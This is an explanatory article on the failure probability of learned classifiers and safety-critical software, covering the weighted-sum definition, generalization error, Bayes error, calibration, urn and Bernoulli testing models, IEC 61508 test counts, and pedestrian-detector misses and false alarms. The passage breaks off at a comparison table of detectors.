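# The failure probability of a learned classifier

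## What the failure probability of a classifier is

A classifier is a program that gives each input one label from a fixed list. Spam filters are classifiers, as is the part of a driver-assistance system that determines whether a camera image contains a pedestrian. In a learned classifier, the rule for choosing a label comes from fitting a mathematical model to many examples rather than being written by hand. The classifier's failure probability is the probability that it gives the wrong label to an input drawn at random from a stated distribution.

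Machine learning researchers use this quantity to define what it means for a model to do well on data outside its training examples. Safety engineers use it because their targets set the highest acceptable probability of a harmful event per flight, hour or demand, and they can include a learned component in their calculations only if it has a failure probability too. Both groups define the quantity by the same sum but call it different names.

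### The definition

In *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, a paper from NASA's Ames Research Center on an aircraft braking aid, Pai (2025) writes a trained classifier as a function f: X → Y, where X is the set of all possible inputs and Y is the set of possible outputs (here, labels). The model's output for an input x is f(x). Pai considers static models, which do not keep learning in use. A static model always gives the same output for the same input, so for any particular input it is either always right or always wrong.

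Whether the classifier is right depends on the correct output, y. Pai supposes that a true function g: X → Y maps each input to its correct output, and that people usually do not know this function in full. If they did, they could program it directly and would not need learning. The failure probability also depends on the input distribution, because some inputs occur much more often than others. Pr(x) is the probability that the next input is x. Reliability engineers call the distribution of inputs a system receives in actual use its operational profile.

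The failure probability is then

Pr(f(x) ≠ y) = Σ 1_f(x) Pr(x)

where the sum runs over every x in X. The symbol 1_f(x) is an indicator: it equals 1 if the model's output for x is wrong and 0 if it is right. Multiplying by the indicator strikes out every input that the model handles correctly and keeps the others at full weight, so the result is simply the total probability of the inputs on which the model is wrong.

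Pai interprets the failure probability as a limiting relative frequency. If inputs are drawn at random according to Pr(x), the fraction that the model gets wrong approaches the failure probability as the number of inputs grows without bound. Only the choice of input is random, so even a classifier that always gives the same answer to the same input can have a failure probability.

Zhao, Banks and colleagues wrote the same weighted sum before Pai's paper, in *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (2020), with the operational profile in place of Pr(x). They equated it with the probability of failure on demand, a measure from the safety standard IEC 61508 suited to systems that act only when called on, such as the emergency shutdown system of a nuclear plant.

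### A model with five inputs

Suppose a classifier can receive only five inputs, A to E, and mislabels D and E. Identical copies run at two sites, which differ in the probabilities of these inputs.

| Input | Model's output | 1_f(x) | Pr(x) at site 1 | Pr(x) at site 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | right | 0 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| B | right | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| C | right | 0 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| D | wrong | 1 | 0.04 | 0.15 |
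| E | wrong | 1 | 0.01 | 0.10 |

At site 1 the failure probability is 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.05. At site 2 it is 0.15 + 0.10 = 0.25, five times as high, although the two copies have identical parameters. A failure probability is therefore a property of a model and an input distribution together, and a figure given for the model alone is incomplete.

The model is wrong on two of the five inputs, so a plain count gives yet another number, 0.40. The formula would give the same result if each input had probability 0.20, but neither site has that distribution. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (2022), which uses automated driving as its example of a complex system, also assumes equal probabilities for the failure rate that testers measure, and adds that testers should choose inputs to reflect the distribution they expect in operation. A plain count does no harm with such inputs,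 because common cases appear in the test more often and so count for more.

The weights also matter when improving the model. At site 1, a developer who can repair only one of the two errors should repair D, which lowers the failure probability to 0.01, whereas repairing E lowers it only to 0.04. This ignores how much harm each error does, because the indicator assigns 1 to every error, whether trivial or fatal. A different model that was wrong only on A would have a lower plain count, with one error in five instead of two, but it would fail 60 per cent of the time at site 1.

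Under the frequency reading, the failure probability is the value that the observed share of wrong outputs approaches as a run gets longer, though no finite run has to match it exactly. At site 1, where the failure probability is 0.05, a run of 100 independent inputs contains 5 wrong outputs on average, with a standard deviation of about 2.2, so 3 or 7 wrong outputs would not be unusual. In a run of 10,000, the average is 500 and the standard deviation is about 22, so the observed share will nearly always lie within about half a percentage point of 0.05.

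### Continuous inputs, and other names for the quantity

A sum over inputs presupposes that one could list them. For measurements such as a temperature or a distance, which can take any value in a range, an integral takes the place of the sum:

λ = ∫ 1_f(x) p(x) dx

Here p(x) is a probability density, which measures how concentrated the inputs are around x, and λ is again the failure probability. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) defines λ in this form and notes that it reduces to the sum when the inputs are discrete. Unlike in the five-input example, any single input has probability zero under a density, so an isolated wrong point adds nothing to λ, and only whole regions of wrong inputs count.

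Digital images are discrete, since each pixel takes one of a limited number of values. But the number of possible colour images of only 32 by 32 pixels, with 256 levels for each of the three colour channels, has more than 7,000 digits. Nobody can fill in a table with an entry for each image. Dong and colleagues, who apply the definition to the cameras of underwater vehicles, treat the inputs as continuous and estimate the density from data.

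The failure probability of a classifier is its probability of misclassification per random input. Mitchell (1997), in *Evaluating Hypotheses*, calls it the true error of a hypothesis, where "hypothesis" is the learning theorist's word for a trained rule. Other names for it are error rate, risk and generalization error. Generalization error also has a separate definition, which agrees with this one only under a condition that is easy to overlook.

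### Why it equals the generalization error

The generalization error starts from a loss function, ℓ(f(x), y), a rule that assigns a penalty to the output f(x) when the correct output is y. It is the expected loss when both the input and the correct output come from their joint distribution Pr(x, y), which gives the probability of meeting the input x together with the correct output y:

R(f) = E[ℓ(f(x), y)]

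Other names for R(f) are true error and population risk. The loss can be almost anything. If a missed pedestrian costs ten points and a false alarm one point, R(f) is an average number of points, and no one would mistake it for a probability. The simplest choice is the zero-one loss, which is 1 for a wrong output and 0 for a right one. Pai proves that under this loss the generalization error is exactly the failure probability. The proof takes five steps:

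1. Put the zero-one loss into the definition. The loss is then the indicator, so R(f) = E[1_f(x)].
2. Write out the expectation as a sum over all pairs of an input and a correct output: R(f) = Σ_x,y 1_f(x) Pr(x, y).
3. Take the indicator out of the sum over y: R(f) = Σ_x 1_f(x) Σ_y Pr(x, y).
4. Add up the joint probabilities over y. What remains is the probability of the input alone: R(f) = Σ_x 1_f(x) Pr(x).
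5. Recognise the right-hand side as the failure probability, Pr(f(x) ≠ y).

The proof depends on step 3, which takes the indicator of whether f(x) is wrong out of the sum over y. This is valid only if the indicator does not change with y, and in general it does. The step is sound when each input has a single correct output, g(x), because the joint probability is then zero for every other y, the inner sum has only one nonzero term, and the indicator has one definite value for each x. Pai's set-up includes such a function g, so the proof is valid in that setting. However, the theorem does not state this condition, and a reader would be wrong to apply the theorem to data with ambiguous labels.

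Pai states the result for binary classification because his application has only two labels (a sign is in the image or it is not), and he leaves the extension of his method to more classes for later work. The identity itself already holds for any number of labels, because none of the five steps uses that number and the indicator records only whether the output was right. The definition that Zhao and colleagues give also allows any set of labels. When the output is a number on a scale, such as a predicted temperature, the identity is of little use until someone decides how large a deviation counts as wrong.

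### When one input has several correct outputs

Sometimes the input does not contain enough to settle the label. Two patients with the same readings on every instrument may turn out to have different diseases, and a blurred photograph may fit a cat as well as a dog. The correct output for such an input then varies from one occurrence to the next, and the single indicator per input has to give way to a probability. Write Pr(y | x) for the probability that y is the correct output, given that the input is x. The general form is

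R(f) = Σ_x Pr(x) Σ_y 1[f(x) ≠ y] Pr(y | x) = Σ_x Pr(x) (1 − Pr(f(x) | x))

where 1[f(x) ≠ y] equals 1 if f(x) and y differ and 0 otherwise. Each input now contributes its own probability times the chance that the model's fixed answer is the wrong one on that occasion. If every input has one correct output, that chance is always 0 or 1, and the formula falls back to the earlier sum. The frequency reading survives unchanged, since R(f) is still the share of wrong outputs in an endless run.

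In the five-input example, suppose the correct label for C is "yes" on 70 per cent of its occurrences and "no" on 30 per cent. A model that answers "yes" to C is wrong on 30 per cent of those occurrences, which adds 0.10 × 0.30 = 0.03 to the failure probability at site 1, raising it from 0.05 to 0.08. Answering "no" would add 0.07. Because these are the only two answers, even a model that made no mistakes on A, B, D and E would fail at least 3 per cent of the time at site 1.

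This floor is the irreducible error, or Bayes error. The rule that reaches it, the Bayes classifier, picks for each input the label with the highest Pr(y | x), and its error is

Σ_x Pr(x) (1 − max_y Pr(y | x))

For two labels, 0 and 1, η(x) usually denotes the probability that the correct label for x is 1, and the floor is the average of the smaller of η(x) and 1 − η(x). *Classification Fundamentals*, a set of MIT course notes, contains a short proof that no classifier can do better. Let b be the Bayes classifier and h any other classifier. For a given x, the error probability of h minus that of b is (2η(x) − 1)(1[b(x) = 1] − 1[h(x) = 1]). If η(x) is above one half, b answers 1, and both factors are zero or positive. If η(x) is one half or less, b answers 0, and both factors are zero or negative. The product is therefore never negative, and neither is its average over the inputs.

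Zhao and colleagues split the generalization error into the Bayes error, an approximation error and an estimation error. The approximation error is the difference between the Bayes error and the error of the best model that the chosen type of network could represent. The estimation error is the difference between that best model's error and the error of the model that training produced. More data, better training or another architecture can reduce only the last two parts. However, their formula for the generalization error assumes a ground-truth function with one label per input. Under that assumption the Bayes error is zero, because the ground-truth function is itself a classifier that never errs. Their example of a non-zero Bayes error, an image that different people label differently, belongs to the general form.

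What counts as irreducible error also depends on what the model gets to see and on who decides what is correct, so a failure probability means little unless the source of the correct outputs is specified. Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) give an example in *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration*. The images of CIFAR-10, a standard collection for testing image classifiers, came from internet searches for the name of each class. The makers shrank them to 32 by 32 pixels, and human checkers then removed the mislabelled ones. For a later version, CIFAR-10H, between 47 and 63 people labelled each shrunken test image, and they often disagreed because shrinking had removed detail. If their disagreement is used to measure Pr(y | x), the estimated irreducible error is higher than the test error of an existing image model, a Vision Transformer, which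 is wrong on 0.05 per cent of a two-class version of the test set. No model's error can be lower than the true irreducible error. Ushio and colleagues explain the discrepancy by the different labelling processes behind the two figures. The model's errors are counted against the original labels, while the irreducible error is estimated from the judgements of people who saw only the small images.

### The quantity, its estimate and the model's confidence

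Outside of toy examples, nobody knows the whole input distribution or the correct output for every input, so nobody can compute the failure probability exactly. Instead, people estimate it by collecting a test set of n inputs with known correct outputs, counting the k inputs on which the model is wrong, and reporting k/n. Mitchell calls this share the sample error, to distinguish it from the true error.

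*Evaluating Hypotheses*, a set of University of Minnesota Duluth slides on Mitchell's chapter, describes two ways the estimate can be wrong. If the test inputs were also used to train the model, the sample error is biased low; a model that had merely memorised its examples would score perfectly. Even with fresh inputs, the sample error varies from one test set to the next. At site 1, where the failure probability is 0.05, a test set of 20 independent inputs will contain no errors with probability 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36. A larger test set reduces this variation but doesn't help if the inputs come from the wrong site. A million inputs collected at site 1 would give a very precise estimate of the 0.05 there, but no information about the failure probability of 0.25 at site 2.

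People also confuse the failure probability with the confidence that a model attaches to its answers. A neural network classifier typically computes a score between 0 and 1 for every label, with the scores adding up to 1, and outputs the label with the highest score. A top score of 0.99 does not mean that the failure probability is 0.01, because the model calculates the score for one input, whereas the failure probability depends on how the model's outputs compare with the correct ones over all inputs. If each input has one correct output, a static model that gets an input wrong will get it wrong every time, whatever score it reports.

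Scores carry information about errors if they are calibrated, meaning that they match observed frequencies. For example, among all the inputs for which a calibrated model gives some label a score of 0.9, that label is correct for 90 per cent. Ushio and colleagues note that many models, including modern neural networks, are not calibrated when training ends. They also show that calibration guarantees little about any single input, since a model that always outputs the overall frequency of a class is perfectly calibrated but gives every input the same score.

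Suppose the five-input model reports a confidence of 0.95 in every answer. At site 1 it is perfectly calibrated, because 95 per cent of its answers there are right, and 1 minus its average confidence equals its failure probability of 0.05. But 0.95 is not the probability of a right answer on any single input, since the model is always right on A, B and C and always wrong on D and E. At site 2 the same confidence is too high, because only 75 per cent of the answers there are right.

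An assessor's confidence is different from the failure probability. After reviewing the tests, an assessor may say they are 95 per cent sure that the failure probability is below one in ten thousand. The 95 per cent describes the assessor's knowledge, and more evidence will change it without changing the model's failure probability. Zhao and colleagues treat the failure probability as uncertainty in the world and the assessor's doubt as uncertainty in beliefs about the world.

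### What has to hold for the number to exist

The model has to be fixed, because retraining or updating it changes which inputs it gets wrong and so produces a new failure probability. The correct output has to be known, at least for the inputs in the test set, so that wrong answers can be identified. The input distribution has to be stable for as long as the failure probability is meant to apply. Pai ties this last condition to the length of exposure over which engineers state their safety targets. It is hard to check in a setting such as automated driving, where, according to *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, no one can characterise the distribution perfectly.

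## Reactor shutdown software: how a deterministic program can have a failure probability

A nuclear power station has an emergency system, called a SCRAM device, that shuts the reactor down when something goes wrong. *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process* (Ladkin, 2022) describes a simplified one whose only input is a line that goes "high" when the reactor is in an abnormal state. If the line stays high for a set period, the device must issue a shutdown command, a single high bit. It then clears all its memory and registers, so that nothing carries over to the next run.

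UK nuclear regulations require a statistical evaluation of such systems. The operator must show, to a specified level of confidence, that the system's failure rate in a specified environment is below a specified value. That value comes from an analysis of the whole plant. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain that engineers would ideally model the plant with the computer's reliability as one parameter, then work out how reliable the computer has to be. For shutdown software, that parameter is the probability of failure on demand. Littlewood and Strigini (2022), in *A Critical Response to a Recent Paper by Daniels and Tudor*, report that this probability could be no more than one in a thousand (10⁻³) for the software-based primary protection system at Sizewell B, a British reactor. The plant also had other protections,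 including a hard-wired secondary system.

The device can fail by ignoring a real signal or by issuing the shutdown command without one. The probability of failure on demand covers only ignored signals. Ladkin leaves out false shutdowns because they can happen at any moment and so need a continuous-time model.

Some engineers object to giving software a failure probability. Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, point out that programs do not corrode, wear out or vary in manufacture, as mechanical parts do. They would say that a program's reliability is either 1 or 0. This view has some merit, because a program that starts from the same state and receives the same input will do the same thing every time, which seems to leave no room for chance.

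### The weighted sum in software reliability

Software engineers had a way to define a failure probability for deterministic programs well before machine learning researchers needed one. In the 1970s E. C. Nelson, who wrote *Software reliability study* (1976) with Thayer and Lipow at the American contractor TRW, proposed what reliability engineers call an input-domain model. Testers run the program on randomly chosen inputs and estimate its reliability as the share of runs that succeed.

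Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, a NASA memorandum, wrote the quantity behind that estimate as an integral. Their score function v(x) is 1 if the program's output for x is wrong and 0 if it is right, and their usage distribution Q gives the probabilities of the inputs. If F is the set of inputs on which the program is wrong, its failure probability is

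Q(F) = ∫ v(x) dQ

This is Pai's definition, forty years earlier, with v(x) as the indicator 1_f(x) and Q as the input distribution.

*Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) uses the same construction for the probability of failure on demand. The indicator depends only on the input because software fails systematically, on the same inputs every time.

### An urn full of executions

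In *Software, the Urn Model, and Failure*, Ladkin (2017) explains the same idea with the urn that Jacob Bernoulli used in his 1713 book on probability. The urn contains white and black balls. Someone draws a ball, notes its colour, puts it back and stirs. Because the ball goes back, every draw has the same chance of giving black, whatever the earlier draws gave. A sequence of independent trials with two outcomes and a constant probability of failure is a Bernoulli process. If the person kept the balls, the proportions in the urn would change from draw to draw, and the sequence would no longer be a Bernoulli process.

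To represent a program, Ladkin fills the urn from the program's operating history:

1. Run the program once from its initial state, and take a fresh ball for this execution.
2. Write the serial number of the execution on the ball in blue.
3. Write the input on the ball in red, as a number that stands for that input.
4. Make the ball white if the output agreed with the specification, and black if it did not.
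5. Put the ball in the urn and do the same for the next execution.

Suppose the urn ends up with S balls, of which D(j) have the red number j. The probability of drawing a ball with red number j is D(j)/S, the share of executions that had input j. Balls with the same red number have the same colour because the program is deterministic, so the probability of drawing a black ball is the sum of D(j)/S over the inputs on which the program fails. This is the failure probability, with the observed share of each input in place of Pr(x).

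The urn model also applies to the five-input classifier from the previous section. If 100 executions at site 1 exactly follow the input distribution there, the urn contains 60 white balls for A, 25 for B and 10 for C, plus 4 black balls for D and 1 for E, so the chance of drawing a black ball is 0.05. At site 2, the urn for the same classifier contains 25 black balls. The color of each ball is fixed, so the only randomness is in which ball is drawn, which corresponds to which input comes next.

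The urn contains only past executions, so draws from it resemble the future only if future inputs arrive in the same proportions. Stirring also makes the draws independent, even if the executions that filled the urn were not. The model therefore explains how a deterministic program can have a failure probability, but it cannot show that real demands behave like draws from an urn, which requires knowledge of the application. For reactor protection, Littlewood and Strigini find independence plausible because demands are so infrequent. The previous demand may have been a year ago, so its outcome is unlikely to affect the next one.

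### The conditions for a Bernoulli process

An assessor must first define a trial, with a beginning, an end and two possible outcomes. For the shutdown device, a trial starts with cleared memory and a signal that calls for action, and it ends when the device issues the command or fails to. Ladkin contrasts this with stopping a running program at a random moment and asking whether its computation will succeed. The answer depends on what is in memory at that moment, so there is no single probability to estimate.

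Every trial also has to start from the same state. Ladkin's example is a program with a one-byte counter, which can hold values from 0 to 255. An execution that starts with the counter at 0 runs normally, but one that starts with it at 255 overflows the counter and always fails. If the counter keeps its value between executions, the chance of failure depends on how many executions came before, so the trials are not independent.

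Taken literally, this would restrict the method to stateless programs, whose output depends only on the present input. Ladkin and Littlewood accept that few safety-related programs are stateless in this sense, but they show that many are "effectively" stateless. For example, a program that must react when a temperature rises too fast has to remember earlier readings. An assessor can split it into a part that collects readings and computes the rate of rise, and a second part that acts when the rate is too high and needs no memory. More generally, if a program resets itself at the end of each cycle, the assessor can treat the sequence of readings in one cycle as a single input. This works only if nothing survives the reset. As a counterexample, they describe the Linux kernel, which deliberately leaves part of its working memory uncleared at start-up as a source of random numbers.

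Testers have to notice every failure. In *Software, the Urn Model, and Failure*, a blind person draws the balls and reports "white" or "black" at random. About half the reports will be "white" even if every ball is white, so even a long series of them gives no information about the urn. Real testers have a milder form of this problem when one fault hides another or when nobody checks the output.

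Finally, the test inputs have to follow the same distribution as the inputs in use. Ladkin and Littlewood illustrate this with software that has a maintenance mode, which a rare combination of inputs switches on. The maker's records leave that mode out because it isn't part of normal operation. If that combination occasionally occurs in the customer's plant, the software will stop performing its safety function, even though the customer's inputs otherwise match the records exactly.

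### How many demands without a failure

Under these conditions the number of test demands follows from a short calculation. A device with failure probability p handles n independent demands without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95 per cent confidence that p is below some target p₀, testers choose n so large that a device exactly at the target would have at most a 5 per cent chance of a clean run:

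(1 − p₀)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p₀). Since ln 0.05 is about −3.0 and ln(1 − p₀) is close to −p₀ for small p₀, n is about 3/p₀. For 99 per cent confidence, ln 0.01 is about −4.6 and n is about 4.6/p₀. For a target of 10⁻³, these approximations give 3,000 and 4,600 demands, and the exact numbers are 2,995 and 4,603. Littlewood and Strigini report that statistical testing eventually demonstrated the Sizewell B target with high confidence.

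The 95 per cent means that a device no better than the target would pass the test at most one time in twenty. To calculate the probability that p is below p₀ given a clean run, an assessor also needs a prior, which states how plausible each value of p was before the test. If all values from 0 to 1 were equally plausible, that probability is 1 − (1 − p₀)ⁿ⁺¹, which is practically 95 per cent.

The safety standard IEC 61508 sorts safety functions into four safety integrity levels (SIL), each with a band of acceptable failure probabilities. Annex D of Part 7 lists how many failure-free demands a program needs for each level. The table compares these figures, as Daniels and Tudor reproduce them, with the numbers that the rule gives for the upper end of each band.

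| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Rule, 95% | Rule, 99% | Annex D, 95% | Annex D, 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 30 | 46 | 300 | 460 |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 300 | 460 | 3,000 | 4,600 |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 3,000 | 4,600 | 30,000 | 46,000 |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 30,000 | 46,000 | 300,000 | 460,000 |

The annex's figures follow the same rule but are ten times higher because they correspond to the lower end of each band. The factors of 3 and 4.6 come from the one-sided calculation above, whereas a two-sided 95 per cent interval would need a factor of about 3.7. So Littlewood and Strigini seem to be mistaken when they criticise the annex, in a footnote to their 2022 letter, for using two-sided confidence intervals when users only care whether p is too large.

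The rule covers only runs without failures. Testers who want to allow one failure need about 4.7/p₀ demands for 95 per cent confidence, provided nobody changes the program during the test. If engineers repair the fault, they have a new program with its own failure probability. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a bad repair can make a program worse by any amount, and they see no way to gain confidence in a repair except by running the program for a long time without failure.

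### Why testing alone cannot show very small probabilities

Shutdown software is an easy case because its targets are modest. Some civil aviation requirements are as strict as 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failure conditions per hour. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that even at that rate, one critical system in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have a probability of about 0.1 of at least one such failure over 30 years. By the rule of 3/p₀, with hours in place of demands, demonstrating that rate takes 3 billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years on a single machine and 340 years on a thousand machines in parallel.

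Their own argument uses Bayesian statistics, in which evidence updates a prior belief. Let λ be the program's unknown failure rate per hour, so that its chance of surviving a further t hours is e^(−λt). They start from ignorance, with every value of λ equally plausible. After t₀ hours without a failure, the probability density of λ is t₀e^(−λt₀). Averaging the survival chance over that density gives

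P(no failure in the next t hours) = ∫ e^(−λt) t₀ e^(−λt₀) dλ = t₀/(t₀ + t)

where the integral runs over all λ from zero upwards. When t equals t₀, the result is one half. A thousand hours without a failure therefore justify an even bet on a thousand more. For an even chance of surviving 10⁹ hours, someone would first have to watch the program for 10⁹ hours.

A stronger prior shortens the test, but then the confidence comes from the prior. In one example, the requirement is an even chance of surviving a million hours, and the test lasts a thousand hours. With one prior that leads to the required conclusion, the assessor had to put the chance of surviving a million hours at 46 per cent before the test began.

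Finding and repairing faults has a similar limit, because the faults that cause failures most often show up first and each later repair improves the program less. Littlewood and Strigini analysed a command and control system for which, after the 40th failure, the total test time was 22 times the estimated mean time to failure. After the 130th, it was 70 times. They also cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of execution.

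Eckhardt and Lee show why redundant programs, even those written by separate teams, fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent. If two programs each fail on one demand in a thousand, independence would mean that both fail on one demand in a million. Let θ(x) be the share of all programs written to the same specification that fail on input x. The failure probability of a randomly chosen program is the average of θ(x) over the input distribution, and the probability that two randomly chosen programs both fail is the average of θ(x)². The second probability equals the square of the first plus the variance of θ(x), so the failures are independent only if every input is equally difficult.

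For example, suppose 1 per cent of inputs are hard and a tenth of all programs fail on each of them, while no program fails on the rest. An average program has a failure probability of 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001. Two programs both fail with probability 0.01 × 0.1² = 0.0001. If their failures were independent, that probability would be 0.001² = 0.000001, which is a hundred times smaller.

Designers can instead avoid making the plant depend on extremely reliable software. Draft UK guidance from 1991, which Littlewood and Strigini cite, barred assessors from assuming a failure probability below 10⁻⁴ for safety-critical software. A plant that needs a lower probability must get it from separate protections. Supporting a claim of 10⁻⁴ with 99 per cent confidence takes 46,000 demands without a failure, which is a large but not unreasonable amount of testing.

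### The dispute of 2022

Both sides of the 2022 dispute accept that testing cannot demonstrate 10⁻⁹. They disagree about whether to model software failures as a Bernoulli process, an approach Daniels and Tudor call "fundamentally flawed". They grant that an execution can end in success or failure, but reject the assumption that the probability of success stays the same from one execution to the next. They allow an exception for an interlock written in pure logic with no stored state. The simplified shutdown device is close to that exception, so the disagreement is about how much other software qualifies.

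Daniels and Tudor's first example is a program that adds one to a 16-bit counter at every execution. After 65,535 the counter wraps around to zero, and the program gives a wrong output. An observer of 65,535 correct executions would be highly confident in the program just before it was certain to fail. Ladkin rightly replies that they have not defined a trial. If every execution starts from a reset, the counter never gets near its limit. If the counter carries over between executions, the executions are not independent, and no competent assessor would use the model.

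The example also misstates what follows from the model. A clean run of 65,535 executions supports the claim, at 95 per cent confidence, that the failure probability is below about 4.6 × 10⁻⁵, but not the claim that the program is correct. If the counter goes on cycling, the program fails once in 65,536 executions, or about 1.5 × 10⁻⁵, which is within the bound. The model is wrong about the next execution, which will fail, because it assigns that execution the same small failure probability as any other.

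The second example is a program that mishandles 29 February. Started on 1 March 2016, it would have run for 35,040 hours without a failure and then failed on 29 February 2020. Ladkin answers that the date is an input to this program and that the record by definition contains no future dates, so it supports no conclusion about them. Littlewood and Strigini call it a textbook mistake to assess such a program without a proper sample of the dates on which it will run.

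That answers the example, but in practice the assessor has to know that the date is an input. Ladkin retells a case in which experimenters jammed satellite navigation signals in the North Sea and took a ship through the area, and the ship's radar stopped working. Its manufacturer said that the radar did not use GPS, but one small component turned out to depend on GPS for its timing. Ladkin and Littlewood describe a similar surprise during an assessment of a system whose developer had tried to avoid any dependence on GPS. No number of failure-free demands with the signal present would have revealed either fault. Daniels and Tudor's objection therefore holds here as a warning that the conditions are hard to check.

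They also argue that running a million copies of a program for an hour each isn't the same as running one copy for a million hours. Ladkin translates hours into trials and finds the two experiments equivalent. Ladkin is right about programs that start every trial from a reset, because the number of copies then makes no difference. Their argument holds for software that keeps running without a reset. In the example of the counter, a million copies that each execute once never reach the wrap-around, while a single copy that executes a million times reaches it 15 times.

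Two further objections are weaker. Daniels and Tudor note that faults cluster in a few components of a program. This helps someone find faults, but it does not affect the share of demands on which an unchanged program fails. They also mention hidden features that an unusual key sequence triggers. Ladkin answers that if such sequences occur at random, they enter the sum like any other failing input. He concedes that the modelling becomes difficult if they do not. An attacker who chooses the trigger would be such a case.

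As an alternative, Daniels and Tudor propose careful development with formal methods, which prove mathematically that a program meets its specification. Tudor's company makes a tool of this kind. They point to nearly 30 years of experience with DO-178B and its successor DO-178C, the standards for airborne software. They write that in that time nobody has attributed the loss of an airliner in passenger service to software that failed to implement its requirements correctly. Littlewood and Strigini reply that this is itself an informal statistical argument. Their 1993 paper gives a formula for the strength of such an argument. If a development method has succeeded on all n earlier projects, and the assessor had no prior opinion of it, the probability that it succeeds on the next is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Twenty successes out of twenty give 21/22, or about 95 per cent, and someone would have to show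 that each of the twenty finished products met its target.

The airliner record also leaves out cases where the software met its requirements but the requirements were wrong. Daniels and Tudor acknowledge this and cite the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, in which the software correctly implemented a requirement that made it push the nose down after a sensor failed. A failure probability measured against the specification would miss these cases too, because it would count those executions as successes.

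### How the standards divide, and Pai's question about learned models

The standards reflect the same division. The third part of IEC 61508 recommends probabilistic testing, and Annex D's table for existing software with an operating record is only guidance. Ladkin and Littlewood find it odd that the standard sets a reliability target for a safety function but does not require anyone to demonstrate the software's share of that target. It recommends development methods instead.

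DO-178C does not assign software a failure rate based on how rigorously a team developed it. Daniels and Tudor read the standard as rejecting statistical techniques altogether, but the passage they quote concerns predictions based on development metrics, such as code structure or the rate at which developers find defects, rather than on running the finished program on randomly chosen demands.

In *Machine learning failure modes and failure rates*, an August 2023 message to a mailing list of safety engineers, Pai asked whether a learned model has a failure rate. Committees of the standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE were then writing guidance for aircraft systems with models that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before use. Pai reported that opinion was already split, just as it was over conventional software. He also thought that EASA, the European aviation regulator, contradicted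 itself by accepting failure rates for learned models but not for software. Ladkin (2024), in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, wrote that statistical techniques could in theory be used on learned models, which most people treat as black boxes, but that such techniques were still controversial for safety-related software.

A stateless neural network meets some of the conditions more easily than ordinary software does. A network that classifies single images computes a fixed function of the pixel values. It has no counter or memory of earlier images, so it needs no reset between trials. A trial is also easy to define, as one input image and one output label. Hidden inputs are less of a worry, because a clock or satellite signal cannot affect the network's arithmetic unless someone supplies it as an input. These advantages do not extend to the ordinary software around the network,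 such as the program that reads the camera, or to networks that keep adapting in use, such as the controller that Ladkin describes in a modified F-15 fighter, which NASA flew in the early 2000s.

Failures are much harder to notice in a learned classifier than in a shutdown device. The tester of a shutdown device knows from the signal what the device should do. A learned classifier has no such specification, so its testers need an oracle, a source of correct outputs. For images, this is usually a person who labels them. Nobody supplies these labels in normal use, so a million images without a reported error may include errors that nobody noticed.

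The input distribution is also harder to determine for a classifier. Reactor operators have decades of experience with the conditions in which their devices work, whereas a camera on a road or under water meets scenes that no one has catalogued, and estimating their probabilities is itself a research problem. Discussing an operating system with a long failure-free record, Ladkin and Littlewood write that exactly the same small subset of possible inputs would have to occur again in future use. No image classifier could meet that requirement, because almost no photograph recurs pixel for pixel. But the derivation of the test rule requires that test inputs and future inputs be independent draws from one distribution, and a classifier can satisfy that without seeing the same image twice.

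The images in a test are often not independent. Demands on a reactor's protection system may be a year apart, but a camera that records 30 frames a second collects 3,000 images in 100 seconds. The rule requires 3,000 demands for a target of 10⁻³, but if all the images show the same scene, they may provide little more evidence than a single demand.

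## Pedestrian detection: which errors count, and over which inputs

A pedestrian detector in a car checks camera images for people so that an emergency brake can act in time. On most roads, nearly all of those images contain nobody, so errors on the few images with people, which matter most, may add very little to the failure probability.

### Misses and false alarms

Suppose a car records a million frames, of which 10,000 contain a pedestrian. Its detector misses the pedestrian in half of these and makes no other errors. It is wrong on 5,000 frames, so its failure probability is 0.005. A program that labelled every frame "no pedestrian" would have a failure probability of only 0.01.

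The miss probability is the failure probability restricted to inputs that do contain a pedestrian. Here it is 5,000/10,000, or 0.5. For any set of inputs B, the failure probability conditional on B is

Pr(f(x) ≠ y | x ∈ B) = Σ_x∈B 1_f(x) Pr(x) / Σ_x∈B Pr(x)

The numerator adds up the probabilities of the inputs in B that the classifier gets wrong, and the denominator is the probability of B. B can be a class, such as images with a pedestrian, or a situation, such as images taken at night. If B is the images without a pedestrian, the formula gives the false alarm probability. The overall failure probability is the average of the miss and false alarm probabilities, weighted by how common each kind of image is, which here is 0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0 = 0.005.

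If the same car moves to a city where 10 per cent of frames contain a pedestrian, and the detector still misses the pedestrian in half of those frames, its failure probability rises to 0.05 while its miss probability stays at 0.5. The miss probability still depends on which pedestrians the car meets, since a detector may find people by day and miss them at night.

Testers estimate the miss probability with the false negative rate, the share of test images containing a pedestrian in which the detector finds none. Only images containing a pedestrian count as trials, so a target of one in a thousand requires about 3,000 independent images of this kind with no misses. If 1 per cent of frames contain a pedestrian, testers must record about 300,000 frames.

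### Weighting errors by harm

The table adds a detector that misses fewer pedestrians but raises many false alarms.

| Detector | Missed frames | False alarms | Failure probability | Miss probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misses half | 5,000 | 0 | 0.005 | 0.5 |
| Always answers "no" | 10,000 | 0 | 0.010 | 1.0 |
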